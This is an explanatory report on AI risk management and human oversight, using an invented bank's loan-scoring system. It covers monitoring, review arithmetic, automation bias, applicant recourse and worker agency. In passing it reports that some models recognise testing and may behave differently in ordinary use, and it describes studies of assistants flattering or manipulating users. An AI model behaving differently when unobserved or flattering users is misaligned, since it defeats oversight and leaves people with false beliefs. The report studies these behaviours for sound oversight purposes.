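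Tests for capabilities have the same weakness as the bank's 300 cases, because a model that fails a dangerous task may succeed with better instructions or tools. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter "ASL-3" protections as a precaution. It had not established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but it could no longer rule that out. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, and Rao and colleagues note that this raises the suspicion that they behave differently in ordinary use.

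Developers write these frameworks themselves and can change them. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This may be realistic, but it makes the threshold less dependable as competition increases.

The bank can borrow the idea of deciding in advance which new abilities require a new decision. If an update from the developer lets the loan system contact applicants or approve loans by itself, the bank should treat the updated system as new and repeat the risk rating, even if the developer calls the update minor.

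### Monitoring, incidents and switching off

Rao and colleagues divide monitoring after release into six categories. At the bank they would mean roughly the following:

- Functionality: do the people whom the system recommends still repay as expected?
- Operations: is the system available when officers need it?
- Human factors: do officers understand the recommendations, and how often do they override them?
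- Security: is anyone manipulating applications to get a better result?
- Compliance: is the bank keeping the records and sending the notices that the law requires?
- Large-scale impacts: are whole groups or neighbourhoods losing access to credit?

Repayment is the best evidence on functionality, but a borrower may take a year to fall behind, so the credit manager needs earlier signs, such as a change in the kinds of people applying or a rise in successful appeals. NIST wants organisations to include reports and appeals from affected people when they evaluate a system. Somebody has to count the appeals by cause, because twenty successful appeals about out-of-date salaries, for example, point to a faulty data feed.

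Monitoring has little value unless the bank has decided what it will do about a bad result. Participants in NIST's workshops said it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor had detected something unusual. The bank could decide in advance that if reviewers find more than 5% wrongful refusals in any employment group in a month, officers will stop seeing recommendations for that group until analysts have found the cause.

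Suppose a software update makes the system read monthly incomes as yearly ones, and the bank refuses loans to 600 people before anyone notices. The operations manager turns off the recommendations, and officers go back to assessing applications without them. Staff find the 600 applicants, tell them what happened and reassess their cases without waiting for complaints. The incident log records when the fault began, who noticed it, how many people it affected and which earlier check should have caught it. If staff close the log when the fault is repaired, before the cases are reassessed, the refused applicants may never get their loans.

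The bank also needs a plan for retiring the system. Before it is switched off, the head of lending has to check whether other programs use its scores, for instance to set credit card limits. The bank must keep the records it needs to answer later disputes and make sure the developer returns or deletes customers' data. It also needs enough officers who can still assess applications without the system. Otherwise, it will find it hard to retire the system, or even to turn it off for a day.

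### How many organisations do this, and what gets in the way?

Reliable figures are scarce, and most surveys ask managers to describe their own organisations. In a survey published by the consultancy McKinsey in March 2025, 27% of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said employees reviewed all of its output before use. A similar share said employees checked a fifth of it or less. Managers have some reason to exaggerate these checks, so the true share of organisations that review everything may be lower. The survey also covered only one practice, and an organisation that reviews every output may still have no inventory of its AI systems or plan for incidents.

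The evidence about developers of advanced models is slightly better, because outsiders can read what they publish. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter regulation of AI, graded seven of them in summer 2025. It found that only three, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. Some companies may have done tests that they did not report.

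To study the obstacles to monitoring AI systems, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Rao and colleagues found broad agreement that organisations should monitor AI systems after release, but no settled methods for doing so. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one participant said. Others did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

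Much of the difficulty arises because one organisation develops the model and another deploys it. The developer may not know how customers use its model unless they tell it, and the deployer often cannot see inside the model or find out what an update changed. Contracts and privacy law can stop either from sharing records that would help the other. Before signing the contract, when it has the most bargaining power, the invented bank could ask to be notified of every update.

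Participants also named cost, administrative burden, competitive pressure and a shortage of qualified staff. People cannot always check outputs as fast as a growing system produces them, so some organisations consider using another AI model to judge the outputs, though that model also needs testing.

Human factors drew more comments in the workshops than most other subjects, and made up a larger share of those comments than of the published papers. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected this area. People who attend a workshop on monitoring are probably more interested in monitoring than most, and the report concentrates on generative AI, so it cannot show how common these problems are among banks with conventional scoring models. But several of the obstacles, including poor information from suppliers and a lack of trained staff, would affect those banks too.

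## Do human overseers catch the errors?

Human overseers catch some of an AI system's errors and add others. Across hundreds of experiments, people working with an AI system do better on average than people alone, but worse than the person or the system alone, whichever is better. Whether review helps an organisation depends on how often its system is wrong and how well its reviewers recognise the errors.

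### When review removes more errors than it adds

Suppose that 5% of the invented bank's 40,000 recommendations a year are wrong. Most of these 2,000 errors are ordinary misjudgements, such as refusing someone who would have repaid, and only a few are the serious failures that the bank limits to 0.1%. Loan officers review every recommendation and catch 40% of the errors, which removes 800. They also wrongly overturn 2% of the 38,000 correct recommendations, which adds 760, so their reviews reduce the total only from 2,000 to 1,960.

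To turn this into a general rule, let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong. Let *c* be the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that officers put right, and *f* the false-override rate, the share of correct ones that they overturn. For each recommendation, review removes *c* × *e* errors on average and adds *f* × (1 − *e*). If all errors are equally costly, review helps only if the first quantity is larger than the second, which means:

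*c* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

The officers' ratio has to exceed the right-hand side. In the example, their ratio is 40 / 2, or 20, and the right-hand side is 0.95 / 0.05, or 19, so it is only just high enough. The table shows what the same officers would achieve with better and worse systems.

| System's error rate | Bar | Errors without review | Errors removed | Errors added | Errors after review |
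|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 8,000 | 3,200 | 640 | 5,440 |
| 10% | 9 | 4,000 | 1,600 | 720 | 3,120 |
| 5% | 19 | 2,000 | 800 | 760 | 1,960 |
| 2% | 49 | 800 | 320 | 784 | 1,264 |
| 1% | 99 | 400 | 160 | 792 | 1,032 |

The more accurate the system, the harder it is for reviewers to improve on it. If the developer cut the error rate from 5% to 1% and the officers reviewed recommendations as before, their review would more than double the number of errors. If they still caught 40% of errors, they would have to overturn fewer than about 0.4% of correct recommendations to reduce the total.

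The bank cannot learn either rate by counting overrides, because the count doesn't separate correct overrides from mistaken ones. In the first example, almost half of the officers' 1,560 overrides are mistakes. The bank could instead mix in old cases whose right answers it knows, but it would need many of them. By the rule of three, it would need about 750 correct recommendations with no wrongful override to be confident that the false-override rate was below 0.4%.

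The rule changes if some errors do more harm than others. Suppose 5% of approvals and 5% of refusals are wrong, and a loan that someone cannot afford does five times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. Overturning approvals then reduces harm if an officer is more than 3.8 times as likely to overturn a wrong approval as a correct one, because each unaffordable loan she stops prevents as much harm as five wrongful refusals cause. For refusals, she must be more than 95 times as likely to overturn a wrong one as a correct one. A bank that applied these weights strictly would make refusals very hard to reverse, so somebody should check the weights as carefully as the officers' decisions.

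### What happens when people review AI

The most useful experiments measure how well people do alone, how well the AI does alone, and how well people do with its help. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores vary), but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

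When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse by 0.54. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as at the bank.

One set of tests in the analysis used the same design for different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time in each, so the bar was always 0.73 / 0.27, or 2.7. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, a loan officer who predicts repayment less well than the AI will probably also be poor at spotting its mistakes. This supports Himmelreich's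 case for deferring to the AI, at least where it is clearly better.

The same team repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and analyse the studies. It covered 420 papers by October 2026 and found a similar pattern. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of the better of the two working alone, the people or the AI, although only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone. The researchers checked small samples of the agents' work. They excluded simple predictive models, so the 2024 analysis is a better guide to a loan-scoring system.

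Research on government is less encouraging. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) compared 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents with studies of how people use such systems. Most of the studies suggested that people cannot reliably do what the policies require. Police officers in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

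*Man and machine* (2026), a later review of research on courts, describes a trial in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. Their error rates in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges without the tool. But another study found that some judges did better than the algorithm, so a poor average can hide reviewers who are worth listening to.

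*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) tested people reviewing an algorithm in a field experiment on loan applications, and found that evaluators and the algorithm together outperformed either alone. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compared people with an algorithm in a randomised experiment in car lending, but did not test people reviewing the algorithm. The algorithm's decisions produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than people's decisions.

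In an interview for Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu said that most of the algorithm's recommendations were right and that the gains came from a small number of well-chosen corrections. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. The review reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing risky approvals, so both applicants and the lender benefited. These evaluators evidently chose their corrections well enough to improve decisions, but a bank cannot assume that its own officers would.

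### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias can lead an officer to follow a wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem, such as a forged payslip, because the system did not flag it. People can also reject correct advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In the arithmetic, automation bias lowers the catch rate and algorithm aversion raises the false-override rate.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors' reasoning, describes one of the clearest measurements of automation bias, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but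 only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

These figures allow a rough test of the rule. The inexperienced radiologists caught 19.8% of wrong suggestions and spoiled 20.3% of correct ones, a ratio of about 1. The very experienced radiologists had a ratio of about 2.6. Because 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong, the ratio had to exceed 28/12, or about 2.3, for radiologists to improve on the suggestions. The very experienced improved on them slightly, and the inexperienced made them worse. Few real products would be wrong so often. If a system were wrong 5% of the time, the ratio would have to exceed 19, far more than 2.6.

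Other experiments have found more algorithm aversion than automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. The two groups followed wrong advice at rates of only 9.0% and 3.9%, and both rejected correct advice significantly more often. A bank that trained its officers only to be suspicious of the system could therefore lead them to reject more correct advice.

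Differences between participants and tasks may explain some of the disagreement. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their usual work found much weaker bias or none. The radiologists are a partial exception because they were experts doing a familiar task, but with a simulated system.

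The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. Requiring reviewers to give a written reason only when they override the AI also makes correcting it more work than accepting its answer.

Much of this evidence comes from artificial tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the field for this and for producing many frameworks but little observation of overseers at work. An hour-long experiment can show that a screen design makes people careless during the task, but it is weak evidence of how an officer will work after months in the job.

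### Can overseers prevent discrimination?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first asked 528 members of the public to play job and loan applicants. The applicants added up numbers against the clock to simulate work. To simulate repaying a loan, they received money to invest and decided how much to return to the lender.

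The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI. The "generic" version took account of gender and nationality, and gave higher grades to men and Germans. The "fair" version left out both. Each professional then chose between applicants in 12 pairs, with help from one of the two versions or with no AI, and earned more if a chosen applicant did well. The researchers told those who had the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

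The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. The fair AI removed this tendency, but with the generic AI they discriminated against women and Italians. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by following it every time, and as a group they earned no more than people without AI.

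In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they represented their employer's point of view and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They put the company's interests above their own idea of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override, and said they could not judge their decisions without learning the outcomes.

Participants in the experiment played a game for a few euros, and professionals might behave differently with real applicants and a compliance department. But the result is still a reason for the bank not to rely on officers to correct a biased model, even after warning them. The bank needs to correct the model, then check whether officers override it more often for some groups than others.

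### Do explanations reduce wrong reliance?

An explanation can help an officer notice a bad recommendation, but it can also persuade her to accept it. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong or the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, explanations made no significant difference to performance.

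The 2026 analysis did link explanations to larger gains over people working alone, but larger gains don't necessarily mean better oversight. If a system is usually right, an explanation that only makes people more likely to follow it will improve their results without helping them catch more errors. The studies with explanations may also have differed in other ways, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge.

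How easily the officer can check the explanation is a more useful distinction. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises earlier experiments, reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. If the bank's system gives an income of €1,400 a month as its reason for recommending refusal, the officer can check the payslip, but if it shows only that "employment history" counted against the applicant, the officer has nothing to compare it with.

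In the loan experiment by Wang and colleagues, some evaluators could see the main factors behind each recommendation. According to Lu, this made their disagreements more accurate but not much more frequent. They could see when the factors were inconsistent, and overriding tended to help in those cases. This kind of explanation improves the ratio of catches to false overrides, which a general warning to be sceptical might not do.

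Organisations often measure things other than error detection, such as whether explanations increase trust. Peters and Visser (2023) report in *The Importance of Distrust in AI* that research on this is mixed, and point out that an explanation may lower trust by revealing a fault. Reviewers' confidence is an equally poor measure. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned display of an AI agent's work helped reviewers find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final accuracy hardly changed.

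### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning risk model to pick out childcare benefit claims that might be incorrect or fraudulent. Amnesty International investigated the system in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The model gave claims a risk score and treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of higher risk. An official then reviewed the highest-scoring claims, but was not told why the model had flagged them.

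Once a suspicion was confirmed, the authority could stop payments during an investigation and reclaim a family's entire benefit over a small mistake, such as a missing signature. It wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, many of them with low incomes or migrant backgrounds, and some fell deeply into debt. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The model was only one cause, because the same harsh rules also hurt families whom officials had selected in other ways.

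The review gave so little protection because an official who does not know the reason for a flag can only search the file for something irregular. Suppose the model flags 1,000 families and 900 of them are honest. If a third of the honest families have a small fault in their paperwork, she will find faults that seem to confirm 300 mistaken suspicions. She has checked for errors by the parents but not by the model, so she cannot tell a family whose score was high because of its nationality from one that claimed for hours the nursery never provided.

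If she had seen the reasons for a flag, she could have rejected one that depended on nationality and reported the model to her managers. The Joint Research Centre's experiment suggests that this might not have been enough, since the bias still influenced participants who knew about it. Each official also saw only flagged families, so none could easily notice that the model was selecting foreigners too often. Detecting that pattern is the role of systemic oversight.

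### Blaming the reviewer

A human reviewer can make a doubtful system look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. The court had concerns about errors and bias, but allowed judges to use the scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion and received a list of warnings. Green argues that the court should have examined the program's quality more closely, because judges' discretion was unlikely to correct its faults.

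Green also found that oversight rules move responsibility from the people who choose and design a system to front-line staff, who have little say in those decisions. Austria's employment service, for example, promoted a job-seeker assessment algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it described the algorithm as a "second opinion" for its staff. An organisation that makes both claims can take credit when the algorithm works and blame an employee when it fails.

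The invented bank could do the same. With a 5% error rate, its officers catch 40% of the errors and miss 1,200 a year. If a newspaper reports one of those, the bank can truthfully say that a trained officer approved the decision, and it can discipline her. But nobody has shown that another officer with the same file and the same three minutes would have done better. The people who accepted a 5% error rate and set the time limit had more power to prevent the mistake. A fair investigation would therefore start with how often officers catch errors of that kind in test cases.

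Green proposes "institutional oversight", under which government agencies would have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for a decision, provide evidence that any planned human oversight works, and obtain public approval before using the algorithm. This would put the burden of proof on those who buy the system, but it would also delay good systems, and public approval doesn't guarantee that the evidence is sound. A private bank could adopt the evidence requirement by not counting officer review as a safeguard until it has measured how often officers catch the algorithm's errors and how often they override it when it is right.

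### The case for keeping reviewers

There are reasons besides average accuracy to have a person review decisions. An officer can hear an applicant's objection, give reasons and answer for the result, and the meta-analyses measured none of these. EU law will also require human oversight of systems like the bank's, whether or not it improves accuracy.

Reviewers can have information that the system lacks. LendingClub, an American lending platform, randomly selects some borrowers for people to verify. According to *Second Opinions*, the changes these reviewers made to interest rates predicted defaults beyond what the AI had predicted. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that loan officers at a small-business lender added more to profits when they used "soft" information, which is hard to reduce to numbers. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*,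 Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but more information about the patient's context did.

People may also cope better when conditions change suddenly. In *When Models Fail*, Khoei (2025) studied American car loans around the credit scores at which lenders switch between mostly human and mostly automated decisions. Borrowers just above and just below the threshold are very similar, so differences in their loans can be attributed to the decision method. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the two methods performed about equally well. Afterwards, default rates on automated loans rose relative to those on human-approved loans. The human underwriters had made smaller, shorter loans and had given less weight to credit scores inflated by temporary repayment relief.

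If a crisis raised the error rate of the bank's system from 1% to 20%, the bar would fall from 99 to 4, and officers who had been adding errors would start to remove far more than they added. But the crisis would have to affect about a fifth of all applications for these corrections to offset the errors that the same officers add in normal times. Permanent review is easier to justify if errors in a crisis are much more harmful than ordinary ones.

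The bank could instead have officers decide a random sample of applications without the system, to keep up their skills, and return to full review when monitoring shows problems. It would need spare staff for this. Khoei found that lenders using both automated and human underwriting moved only modestly more loans to human underwriters during the pandemic, because existing staff were busy and hiring was slow.

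### What improves review

Sending reviewers fewer and harder cases lowers the bar. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, describes a lender that passes ambiguous "yellow signal" applications to human risk analysts. Suppose the bank's system identifies 4,000 uncertain recommendations, of which 800 are wrong. The error rate is 20%, so the bar is 4. Officers with the same catch and false-override rates as before would remove 320 errors and add 64. The net gain would be 256, compared with 40 when they reviewed everything, and they would do a tenth of the work.

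This depends on the system estimating its uncertainty accurately, and errors it makes with high confidence will get through. Review can also make decisions less fair. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes a case where the model leans towards approving a loan and the human lender refuses it. If lenders do this more often to members of a disadvantaged group, review produces worse outcomes for that group than the model alone.

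Sterz and colleagues suggest that officers form their own view before they see the AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* summarises experiments in which this reduced over-reliance. A bank that reviewed only 4,000 applications could spare the extra time. Training alone is less promising, since Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

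A simpler display can help too. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, asked 150 loan specialists to assess simplified versions of real applications. Some saw no AI output, some saw a risk score, and others saw only whether the score was above a threshold. With the threshold at 50%, decisions were 4 percentage points more accurate with this yes-or-no signal than with the full score, and 6 points more accurate than with no AI. The specialists also decided about 7% faster with the signal than with the score. Their accuracy was still about 6 points below what the best possible use of the information would have achieved.

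The specialists in that experiment had no useful information beyond what the AI already used, so their best strategy was to follow it. A yes-or-no signal encourages people to follow the AI, partly by hiding how uncertain the system is. The bank might use such a signal for routine applications, but an officer who has just learned of an applicant's new salary needs to know whether that salary could change the result.

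Software can also make evidence easier to check. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that supplied citations to people reviewing requests for court judgments against defendants who had not responded. Reviewers who had the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate across 204 cases and saved time. A bank could build a similar tool that shows the line of the payslip from which the system took an applicant's income, so that the officer can confirm it quickly.

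A more thorough change is to divide the work so that the person and the system no longer make the same decision. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, this was associated with better results relative to both people alone and whichever of the person or system did better alone. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task in advance, too few for a firm conclusion. At the bank, the system could estimate the risk of default from repayment records, while officers verified incomes and asked applicants about anything unusual. Officers would then use information the system lacks to correct the facts that go into the recommendation, instead of guessing when its prediction is wrong.

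## How can users, workers and affected people keep control over their own choices?

An organisation can design for human agency and measure it, but it has to do both separately for each group. An applicant refused by the invented bank needs to know why and have some way to change the result. A customer who asks the bank's AI assistant for advice needs to end up with accurate beliefs and a decision that is still her own. A loan officer needs a say in which parts of the job the system takes over, and enough skill to disagree with it. A single score for all three groups could hide a serious failure in one.

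### What a refused applicant needs

Applicants have the least control of the three groups. The bank can give them more through four features: notice that it uses AI, reasons they can act on, a route to contest the decision, and an alternative to the AI. The law requires some of these in some cases, but a bank can comply and still send a letter like this:

> Thank you for your application. We assessed a range of factors, partly with automated tools, and are unable to offer you a loan at this time. We based this decision on our internal lending criteria. You are welcome to apply again.

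Every sentence may be true, but the applicant can do nothing with it. If the bank used an out-of-date salary, she will not find out, and it may refuse her again for the same reason. A useful letter would be more like this:

> We have refused your application for €8,000 over three years. An AI system compared it with past loans and recommended refusal. A loan officer then made the decision. The main reason was your income. We used €1,400 a month, from a payslip dated January 2025. At €1,600, with nothing else changed, the system would have recommended a loan. If our figure is wrong or out of date, you can send us a recent payslip. If you disagree for another reason, you can contact Ana Ruiz, who did not work on your application and can change the decision. She will reply within five working days. You can also ask an officer to assess your application without the AI system. Taking any of these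 steps will not count against you.

The applicant can check the reason in this letter against her own payslip. Other reasons are accurate but harder to act on. If the problem is a short credit history, she cannot lengthen it by next week, so the bank should tell her in the letter whether it would approve a smaller loan. The €1,600 figure is also a kind of promise, because she may take on extra hours to reach it and then find that the bank has retrained the model and now requires €1,800. The bank should say how long the figure will hold.

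Telling people that AI is involved is most useful before the decision is made. A loan applicant who first learns about the AI from her refusal letter has lost the chance to send extra documents or choose another lender beforehand.

Banks can misread the number of people who contest decisions. Suppose the invented bank refuses 10,000 people a year, 300 of them contest the decision, and 90 win. Few complaints could mean that most refusals are sound, or that most people do not know they can complain. To find out which, senior officers could review a random sample of the uncontested refusals. If 10% of the sample were wrong, the bank could estimate that nobody had contested about 970 wrongful refusals, and that its appeals process had corrected fewer than 9% of all wrongful refusals.

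The bank should also break these figures down by group. If applicants who speak the local language poorly contest decisions half as often as others but win just as often when they do, the letter or the phone line is probably putting them off. The bank could show the letter to a few dozen such customers and ask what they would do next.

An alternative to the AI gives people a choice only if they can realistically use it. If an officer's assessment takes three weeks and the usual route takes a day, an applicant who needs a car for work will take the usual route whatever she thinks of AI. The bank can compare waiting times and count how many people give up partway. It should also tell applicants if officers working alone are less accurate.

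### Manipulation, flattery and dependence

Users have chosen to consult an AI system, so the danger for them is that it influences what they believe and want. Suppose the bank puts an AI assistant in its app. The assistant would manipulate a customer if it steered her towards a larger loan by stressing the low monthly payment and playing down the total cost. If she was obviously keen to lend her savings to a friend and the assistant praised the plan for that reason, it would be flattering her, which researchers call sycophancy. She would be over-dependent if she could no longer pay a bill without asking the assistant whether she should.

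The way developers train assistants can encourage flattery. They often use people's ratings of answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether assistants support agency in six ways. For each one, an AI model wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users and scored them for quality. The researchers kept the best 2,000 and selected 500 that differed from one another. They sent the selected messages, 3,000 in all, to 25 AI models. Another model, OpenAI's o3, marked each answer out of ten, deducting points for listed faults.

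| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a long paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision and promises to follow it | 39.2% |
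| Encourage learning | Asks for help in working out an answer without being told it | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Asks the model to be, say, a romantic partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

No developer did best at everything. Anthropic's models gave the most support to agency overall but were the worst at avoiding value manipulation, scoring 25.1%. Newer models were not always better. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% on social boundaries, while its Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. A bank that buys an assistant should therefore repeat its tests after every update. All 25 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

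The benchmark also depends on contestable ideas about agency. For example, an experienced user may prefer a good guess to a clarifying question. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people rate 900 of the answers, and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The AI marker's agreement with the average human rating was 0.58, while a typical person's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. The AI marker matched average opinion more closely than a typical person did, but people disagreed a good deal about which answers support agency. The researchers advise against treating the scores as a ranking or a target. Each test is also a single message, so the benchmark cannot detect dependence that develops over months.

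In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team defined a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions conflict with her values.

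A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They looked for conversations in which Claude could distort a user's beliefs, for instance by confirming a delusion, or in which the user left moral judgements or personal decisions to it. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". To protect users' privacy, software then summarised groups of similar conversations.

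About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential for distorted beliefs. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or distorted actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. The rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these distortions, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

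The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, then regretted it and told Claude "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who later regret something may never return to say so. Small percentages can still mean many conversations. An assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

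Flattery was the most common way Claude could distort users' beliefs, and outright invention was rare. Typically, a user asked Claude to confirm a suspicion, Claude did so, and the user built on the answer. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was below average when users appeared to have acted against their values, but above average when they appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Organisations can therefore use satisfaction scores to detect regret, but not to detect false beliefs that users still hold.

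These rates are rough. The study covers one company's assistant and looks at each conversation in isolation. More than 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so an error of one level can turn "moderate" into "severe". Sharma and colleagues also found that disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025 among conversations that users had rated, but they could not tell whether the models, the users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

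The invented bank could write its own test messages, such as one from a customer who wants to repay a loan early for peace of mind even though it will cost her more. The assistant should tell her the cost and then help her do it. After releasing the assistant, the bank could ask a sample of borrowers what their loans will cost in total, which would reveal false beliefs that a satisfaction survey would miss. It should report the results separately for customers in financial difficulty, since signs of disempowerment were more common among vulnerable users of Claude.

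### What workers want from AI

Workers differ from customers because their employer usually decides which system they use. Researchers at Stanford University asked what workers themselves would choose. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025, and had 52 AI experts judge what the technology could do. Together they covered 844 tasks that people do on computers. The researchers introduced a Human Agency Scale with five levels:

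- H1: the AI handles the task entirely on its own.
- H2: the AI needs minimal human input to perform at its best.
- H3: the person and the AI are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: the AI needs human input to complete the task successfully.
- H5: the AI cannot function without continuous human involvement.

A higher level is not necessarily better. A loan officer may be glad to leave copying figures from payslips at H1 if it gives her more time to talk to applicants.

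For 46.1% of tasks, workers' attitude to full automation was positive on average, even after the survey had prompted them to think about losing their jobs. Their most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. They were less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed, and in arts, design and media, the average attitude was positive for only 17.1% of tasks.

Workers and experts chose the same level on the scale for only 26.9% of tasks. For 47.5%, workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the experts considered necessary, and for the remaining quarter they chose a lower one. Workers most often preferred H3, the leading choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Experts placed 16 occupations mainly at H1, including computer programmers and travel agents.

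Shao and colleagues present this as a gap between what workers desire and what is technically feasible, but their survey question doesn't clearly measure desire. It asked workers how much collaboration with the AI "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A loan officer who answers "considerable" may want to stay involved, or she may think the AI would make mistakes without her. Such mistrust was common among workers who voiced concerns about AI, 45% of whom doubted its accuracy or reliability. Workers may also hope for too much from partnership, since people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone in the experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues.

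The experts judged the AI of early 2025, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. If workers' preferences have stayed the same, the gap has probably widened.

Investment did not follow workers' wishes closely. When the researchers matched start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator to the tasks in the survey, 41% of the matches involved tasks that workers did not particularly want automated. But the start-ups were spread fairly evenly, so there is little sign that investors sought out work that people wanted to keep.

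The invented bank could run a small version of this survey with its loan officers, but it should ask separately how much human involvement a task needs and how much the officers want. If officers want to keep interviewing applicants even though the system could do it, the bank will know that automating the interviews would take away work they value. The bank should also monitor how officers make decisions once the system is in use because, as Engin points out, people who keep the authority to decide often depend on output from processes they cannot inspect.

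### Does working with AI erode skill?

An officer who rarely assesses applications without AI may get worse at it, which researchers call deskilling. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a 2026 survey of US health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses said they were worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

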